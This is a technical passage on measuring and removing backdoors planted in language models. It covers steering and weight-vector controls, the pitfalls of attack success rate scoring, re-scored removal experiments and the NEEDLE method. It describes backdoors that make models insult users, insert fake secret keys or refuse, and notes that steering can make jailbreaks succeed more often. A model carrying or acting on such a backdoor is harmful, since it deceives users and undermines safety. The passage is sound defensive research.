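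In these simple models, the trained vectors resembled known features for the trigger, such as fruit. In more realistic cases, they produced the response without resembling the trigger. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The trained vectors made it warn about bananas but had no recognisable connection to peanuts. Other trained vectors made an ordinary Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, though the vectors had no clear connection to Mars.

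The ordinary model had no backdoor, but adding a vector could still make it produce a chosen response, so such a vector is not evidence of a backdoor. The team also trained several mutually perpendicular vectors for the same response, so a vector that works need not be the only one. Both findings weaken any claim based only on adding a vector and seeing the behaviour.

It would be unfair to require a backdoor direction computed as a mean difference to outperform an optimised vector, because only the optimised vector is trained on the response. A more useful test is to train vectors for the suspected response and for several arbitrary sentences of similar length, then compare the smallest norm that produces each one. If the suspected response needs a much smaller norm than the others, but not in a clean model, the suspect model probably already has a mechanism for producing it.

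### Controls for weight vectors

The simplest control for a weight vector is random noise with the same length as the vector in each layer, as Ilharco and colleagues used. Matching only the total length gives some layers too little noise and others too much. Suppose a vector has length 3 in a layer with 1 million weights and length 4 in a layer with 9 million, for a total length of 5. Noise of length 5 spread over all 10 million weights would have a length of about 1.6 in the small layer and 4.7 in the large one.

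Random noise is an even weaker control for weight vectors than for activation vectors. In 100 million dimensions, a random vector's cosine with the tested vector is typically about 0.0001. Noise also spreads its effect over all inputs, while the simplest backdoor edit, v uᵀ, uses u to detect the trigger and v to write the response. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, noise with the same norm as this edit changes the output about 1/64 as much on an input that matches u. If noise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, it may have had too little effect on inputs that contain the trigger.

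A stricter control rotates the output side of the edit. If ΔW is the change to a matrix and Q is a random rotation, the researcher applies QΔW instead of ΔW. For any given input to that layer, the two edits change the output by the same amount, but QΔW changes it in a random direction. If subtracting QΔW removes the backdoor just as effectively as subtracting ΔW, the particular directions in which ΔW changes the output cannot be the reason.

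For weight vectors, an unrelated task vector can serve as a meaningful direction for comparison. To test a trigger vector on a CIFAR-100 model, a researcher could take the task vector of a different dataset, scale it to the trigger vector's length in each layer, and subtract it from the same model. Because this task vector comes from real training, it is more likely than noise to affect features the model uses.

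The closest control for a trigger vector is a vector made by repeating the extra training with a fake trigger, using the same images, target label and number of steps. If subtracting this control lowers ASR as much as subtracting the original vector, the original may mostly encode the label, or patches in general. Each control also needs its own search for the scaling strength α, under the same limit on lost clean accuracy, because the best α for one vector may be far too weak or too strong for another.

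Yang and colleagues compared backdoor weight vectors with both noise and shuffled values, while Abdelraheem and colleagues report no such comparison for TBAR. Noise seems unlikely to match TBAR's best results, which removed nearly all of the ASR with little loss of clean accuracy. The control would be more informative for the Blended vector that Abdelraheem and colleagues transferred to SUN397, which did so much damage that an unrelated vector might have lowered ASR too.

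## Measuring the outcome and the side effects

The usefulness of a comparison with random vectors depends on which outcome the researcher measures. Suppose that subtracting a backdoor direction cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 2%, while subtracting random vectors leaves it at 98%. Subtracting the direction has clearly stopped the output the researcher was counting, but the model may still fail to answer the question, or it may have become less safe in ways that nobody measured.

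### What a low attack success rate can hide

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes two ways to score generated text. Exact match requires the output to equal the target, and "contain" scoring requires the target string to appear somewhere in the output. Both count a slight rewording as a failed attack. If the target is "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", a model that starts its refusals with "We are sorry" instead counts as having lost the backdoor, as does a model that produces gibberish.

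Imagine that a researcher puts this backdoor's trigger into 100 ordinary questions and sorts the answers before and after subtracting a vector:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target output | 98 | 2 |
| Another refusal | 0 | 31 |
| Wrong or incoherent | 1 | 27 |
| Correct | 1 | 40 |

ASR falls from 98% to 2%, but the model answers only 40 questions correctly. Whether that is a good score depends on how many it normally gets right without the trigger. If it normally gets 80, the repair has restored about half of its performance, but if it gets only 42 because the questions are hard, the repair is nearly complete. The 31 new refusals suggest that the backdoor still works but produces different wording, while the 27 wrong answers may be damage from the vector. Subtracting the vector on the same questions without the trigger would help to distinguish these causes, because general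 damage would appear there too.

Scoring by keywords, by contrast, can overcount. For a backdoor that causes refusals, Kim and colleagues count any response containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "I do not". This catches most reworded refusals but also some ordinary answers, so they apply the same rule to prompts without the trigger. In one repaired Gemma model, the match rate was 3.00% with or without the trigger, so the remaining ASR probably had nothing to do with the trigger. In one repaired Qwen model, the rate was 15.50% with the trigger and 0.50% without it, so part of the backdoor had survived.

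This baseline matters most when the model sometimes shows the target behaviour without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked words, comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 89% of requests with the trigger and 18% without it, so an ASR of 18% after a repair would mean the trigger no longer had any effect.

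### Re-scoring the attention-head experiments

In 2026, a researcher repeated some of Yu and colleagues' removal experiments and described the results in a forum post. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both with a backdoor that produces a fixed refusal. The researcher set the most important attention heads to zero, or subtracted the vector built from them, and tested each model on 256 triggered prompts not used in its fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash sorted the answers into four categories: good, strange (a suitable answer with irrelevant additions or small errors), wrong, and refused.

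With 32 heads set to zero, Llama gave the exact refusal 65.23% of the time, close to the 69.53% in the original paper. But it still refused about 99% of requests in some form, so the intervention achieved almost nothing. In Qwen, zeroing heads restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones. The model also began to refuse harmless requests on ordinary prompts with only two heads zeroed, before the backdoor had weakened much.

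For the vector, the researcher calculated a "behavioural attack success rate" (BASR):

BASR = 1 − (good answers after removal) / (good answers expected without the trigger)

In the invented example above, with 80 correct answers as the baseline, this gives 1 − 40/80, or 50%. The results for the real models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Good answers after removal | Expected good answers | BASR before | BASR after | Reduction in BASR | Reduction in ASR |
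|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.47 | 65.63 | 100.00 | 53.6 | 46.4 | about 95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.70 | 73.83 | 99.47 | 72.0 | 27.5 | about 75 |

ASR was also a poor guide to which layer to use. In Llama, it was lowest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were the single sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. The 46.4% in the table comes from layer 11, so comparing it with 95% understates the problem. At layer 20, at most about 3% of answers were good, roughly a twentieth of the normal level.

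These results are worth taking seriously because the researcher used the original code, got similar ASR figures and published the raw data. They also labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with Gemini on 91.4% of them. After reading Gemini's reasoning on the 24 disagreements, they decided that Gemini had been wrong in 13 and that they themselves had been wrong in 11. The post's accuracy figure of 95.4% for Gemini depends on that judgement and assumes that every shared label was right. But even if Gemini had been wrong in all 24, an error rate of 9% could not account for the difference between 65% and 99% in Llama.

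However, this is one person's work, has not been peer reviewed, and covers only one kind of backdoor in two models. A fixed refusal is probably close to the worst case for exact scoring, because a chat model can word a refusal in many other ways. Yu and colleagues' wrong-label backdoor has few possible outputs, so rewording should matter much less there. BASR is also 100% both for a vector that does nothing and for one that removes the backdoor completely but leaves the model incoherent, so the categories have to be reported alongside it.

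### Why removing a backdoor can weaken refusals

A repair can also damage behaviour that accuracy tests don't cover. Kim and colleagues orthogonalised Gemma-3-4B's weights against the direction of a backdoor that made the model answer "You are stupid!", which removed the backdoor. The backdoor was unrelated to harmful requests, but after its removal the share of 749 harmful requests that received a harmful response rose from 47.5% to 61.5%.

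They trace this to overlap between the backdoor direction and the directions that control refusal. Their main refusal direction is the mean difference between activations on refused and compliant responses to harmful requests. They then added the three directions along which individual pairs of responses varied most around that mean, giving a four-dimensional refusal subspace. The table gives the backdoor direction's cosine similarity with the main refusal direction and with the closest vector in the subspace, averaged over the layers they edited.

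| Backdoor response | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, subspace | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fake secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Squaring a cosine gives the share of the backdoor direction's squared length that lies in the subspace. For the insult backdoor in Qwen, the main refusal direction accounts for about 8% and the whole subspace for about 35%, so roughly three quarters of the overlap lies outside the main direction. By contrast, most of the refusal backdoor's overlap is with the main direction, as expected when the target output is itself a refusal.

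Adding dimensions to a subspace can only raise these cosines, so they should be compared with a baseline. A random vector in the 2,560 dimensions of these models would typically have a cosine of about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace. All the subspace cosines are well above that, but random vectors are a weak baseline, and the cosines for the fake-key behaviour might be no higher than those for any other behaviour.

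Steering vectors unrelated to backdoors can also overlap with the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, this raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. For one jailbreak template, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect in the five larger models. Yet removing that direction from the vectors typically reduced their effect on jailbreaks by only 15% to 25%. Steering meant only to make a model more helpful can also weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), it cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 86% to 30%.

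### How NEEDLE protects refusals

NEEDLE, the removal method of Kim and colleagues, imposes two conditions on each edited matrix W_new:

bᵀW_new = 0  and  RᵀW_new = RᵀW

Here b is the backdoor direction, scaled to length 1, and the four columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal subspace. The first condition stops the matrix from writing along b. The second keeps whatever it writes along the refusal directions. The smallest edit that satisfies both is

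u = (I − R Rᵀ) b
W_new = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where u is the part of b perpendicular to the refusal subspace.

In a two-dimensional example, a model has a single refusal direction (1, 0) and a backdoor direction b = (0.6, 0.8). A layer output of (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along b. Ordinary orthogonalisation changes the output to (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor but also cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE, with u = (0, 0.8), changes the output to (2, −1.5), which keeps the refusal component at 2 and reduces the component along b to 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.

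Satisfying both conditions requires a larger edit, which moves the output by 2.5 instead of 2. The overlap of 0.6 in this example is close to the 0.59 for the insult backdoor in Qwen. As the overlap approaches 1, u shrinks and the edit grows without limit. If b lay entirely within the refusal subspace, no edit could generally satisfy both conditions.

Edits to earlier layers change the activations that later layers receive, so refusal can still drift when the matrix's refusal output is kept fixed. Kim and colleagues therefore edit layers 12 to 34 in order. After each layer, they run the model and measure how far its four refusal coordinates have drifted from their original values. They then fit a correction to the layer's MLP output matrix by ridge regression, restricted to directions that add nothing along b. In the example, the correction would move the output along (1, −0.75), which raises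 the refusal component by 1 and leaves the component along b unchanged.

They tested each step on the insult backdoor in Gemma with an inserted word as its trigger:

| Version | ASR (%) | Rise in harmful responses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove b, protect nothing | 5.50 | 14.01 |
| Protect the main refusal direction | 2.00 | 11.62 |
| Protect four directions, edit all layers in one step | 3.00 | 7.10 |
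| Protect four directions, edit layer by layer | 2.00 | 6.70 |
| The same with drift correction (full NEEDLE) | 3.00 | 5.83 |

Most of the improvement comes from protecting four directions instead of one. The result is a further 0.87 points better with the drift correction, a difference of about seven of the 749 responses, which is too few to show that the correction helps.

The choice of tokens used to estimate b mattered far more. Removing b without any protection left an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.50% in Gemma and 2.50% in Qwen when b was estimated from all the response tokens, but 100% in Gemma and 9.00% in Qwen when it was estimated from the last prompt token. For the refusal backdoors, Kim and colleagues placed the same ordinary answer after the prompt with and without the trigger, so that the wording of the response cancelled out.

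Four directions may not be necessary. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used optimisation to find a single direction to remove from an ordinary steering vector. They chose it to restore refusals, keep the intended steering effect and avoid refusals of harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreaks succeeded 24.5% of the time without steering and 35.0% with it. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vector lowered this only to 33.6%, while removing the optimised direction lowered it to 15.7%. In a test with one vector, removing four optimised dimensions worked no better than removing one. A mean difference may be a poor estimate of the direction that matters for refusal. If so, NEEDLE might do as well by protecting one optimised direction.

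### NEEDLE's results and what they leave out

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B and six in Qwen3-4B, combining the three responses with two kinds of trigger, and tested each on 200 triggered prompts. They compared NEEDLE with four methods that rely on fine-tuning. The simplest fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples. Overwriting uses the same examples with the trigger added to each prompt, so the model learns to ignore it. CROW trains the model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next. BD-VAX trains copies of the model with synthetic backdoors to find suspicious components, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model. Only NEEDLE and overwriting require a known trigger.

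Each cell shows the Gemma average, then the Qwen average. Capability loss is relative to the backdoored model, so a negative value is an improvement. KL divergence is measured on clean prompts.

| Method | ASR (%) | Capability loss (%) | Change in harmful responses (percentage points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 / 99.08 | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 / 5.00 | 0.48 / 0.72 | +3.95 / −3.74 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
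| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25 / 65.42 | −0.77 / −2.00 | +1.44 / −2.43 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Overwriting | 29.42 / 29.58 | −0.70 / −1.90 | +5.96 / +3.44 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00 / 63.25 | 14.80 / 4.49 | +19.78 / +3.55 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 / 27.75 | −1.64 / −3.89 | +6.49 / +1.35 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR and changed the models least on clean prompts. On a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, it reduced ASR from 100% to 0.50% with no change in harmful responses. In two 4B models backdoored by fine-tuning all the weights, it reduced ASR to 5.00% and 2.00%.

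The averages make the comparison with overwriting look clearer than it is. Overwriting cut ASR to 1% or less for every insult and refusal backdoor. Its high average ASR comes entirely from the fake-key backdoors, where ASR stayed between 84.0% and 91.5%. Those backdoors work only on requests for code, but the overwriting examples were general instructions, unlike NEEDLE's. Overwriting might do much better with coding examples. NEEDLE's safety advantage on the refusal backdoors is clearer. In one Qwen model, overwriting raised the harmful-response rate from 1.20% to 18.69%, while NEEDLE raised it to 2.94%.

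The apparent safety gain in Qwen comes from a single model, whose harmful-response rate fell from 57.01% to 28.49%. In the other five, the rate rose by 1.2 points on average. These changes are measured against backdoored models. Those with the insult backdoor already gave harmful responses to between 37% and 64% of harmful requests, so a small change does not make them safe.

Kim and colleagues used random controls to check the refusal subspace. Removing it from Gemma's activations at one layer cut refusals of harmful requests from 95.3% to 18.0%. Removing equally large components along three sets of random directions left refusals at 56.3%, 72.7% and 81.3%. Removing the subspace clearly had a larger effect, but the random removals also reduced refusals considerably.

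They report no such control for removing the backdoor. Instead, they translated each backdoor direction into the words it promotes. The insult directions gave words such as "stupid" and the fake-key directions gave "KEY" and "SECRET", while random directions gave unrelated words. In Gemma, the fake-key direction also gave "Bad" and "MAGIC", pieces of the trigger word "BadMagic". This is good evidence that the direction contains both the response and the trigger, but removing some other direction might also have stopped the backdoor.

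A bigger gap is that Kim and colleagues did not measure how accurately the repaired models answer triggered prompts. They define success as answering a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, but they checked responses to triggered prompts only for keywords and tested capability only on untriggered prompts. The re-scored Llama results are a reason not to assume that the repaired models answer triggered prompts well. Adding the trigger to the capability benchmarks would show whether they do.

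NEEDLE also assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it. All 12 backdoors had explicit, artificial triggers. Kim and colleagues leave open whether further fine-tuning could restore a removed backdoor.

### What to report when a vector moves between models

A researcher who carries a removal vector from one model to another should make the same measurements on five models: the source before and after subtracting the vector, the target before and after subtracting the carried vector, and the target after subtracting its own vector. The researcher should also make these measurements on the random controls described earlier.

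| Measurement | Prompts | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target, reworded target, wrong and correct answers | With the trigger | Rewording or damage behind a low ASR |
| The same categories | The same prompts without the trigger | A high natural rate of the target behaviour, or damage to ordinary answers |
| Capability | Benchmarks with and without the trigger | Lost skills, or incomplete recovery |
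| Refusals | Harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar | Weaker safety, or excessive caution |

The source model's results show how much a transfer could have achieved. If the vector restores 40 correct answers out of 100 in the target and 45 in the source, the transfer has lost little of the effect. If it restores 78 in the source, the transfer has lost about half.

A test of refusal needs both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe on harmful ones. Li and Kasneci saw this problem in Llama-3.1-8B when they removed the limits on false refusals and on changes to the steering effect. Jailbreak success fell slightly below the unsteered model's, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points.

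A claim of transfer also needs a dose-response curve, which repeats the measurements over a range of strengths α. For the invented model from the start of the section, the counts per 100 prompts might look like this:

| α | Exact target with trigger | Correct with trigger | Correct without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 1 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 42 | 79 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 58 | 76 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 65 |
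| 1.5 | 0 | 9 | 20 |

Choosing the lowest attack success rate (ASR) would select a strength of α = 1.5, where the model is nearly useless. The best repair is at α = 0.75, although 12 attacks still succeed. Testing only α = 1 would show a low ASR but miss the better setting. When the aim is to add a behaviour, the strengths tested should also include negative values.

The researcher should choose the strength, like the layer, on separate prompts and with the same search for every vector. They should also report counts as well as percentages, because zero successes in 200 prompts, as NEEDLE achieved on each fake-key backdoor, is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.
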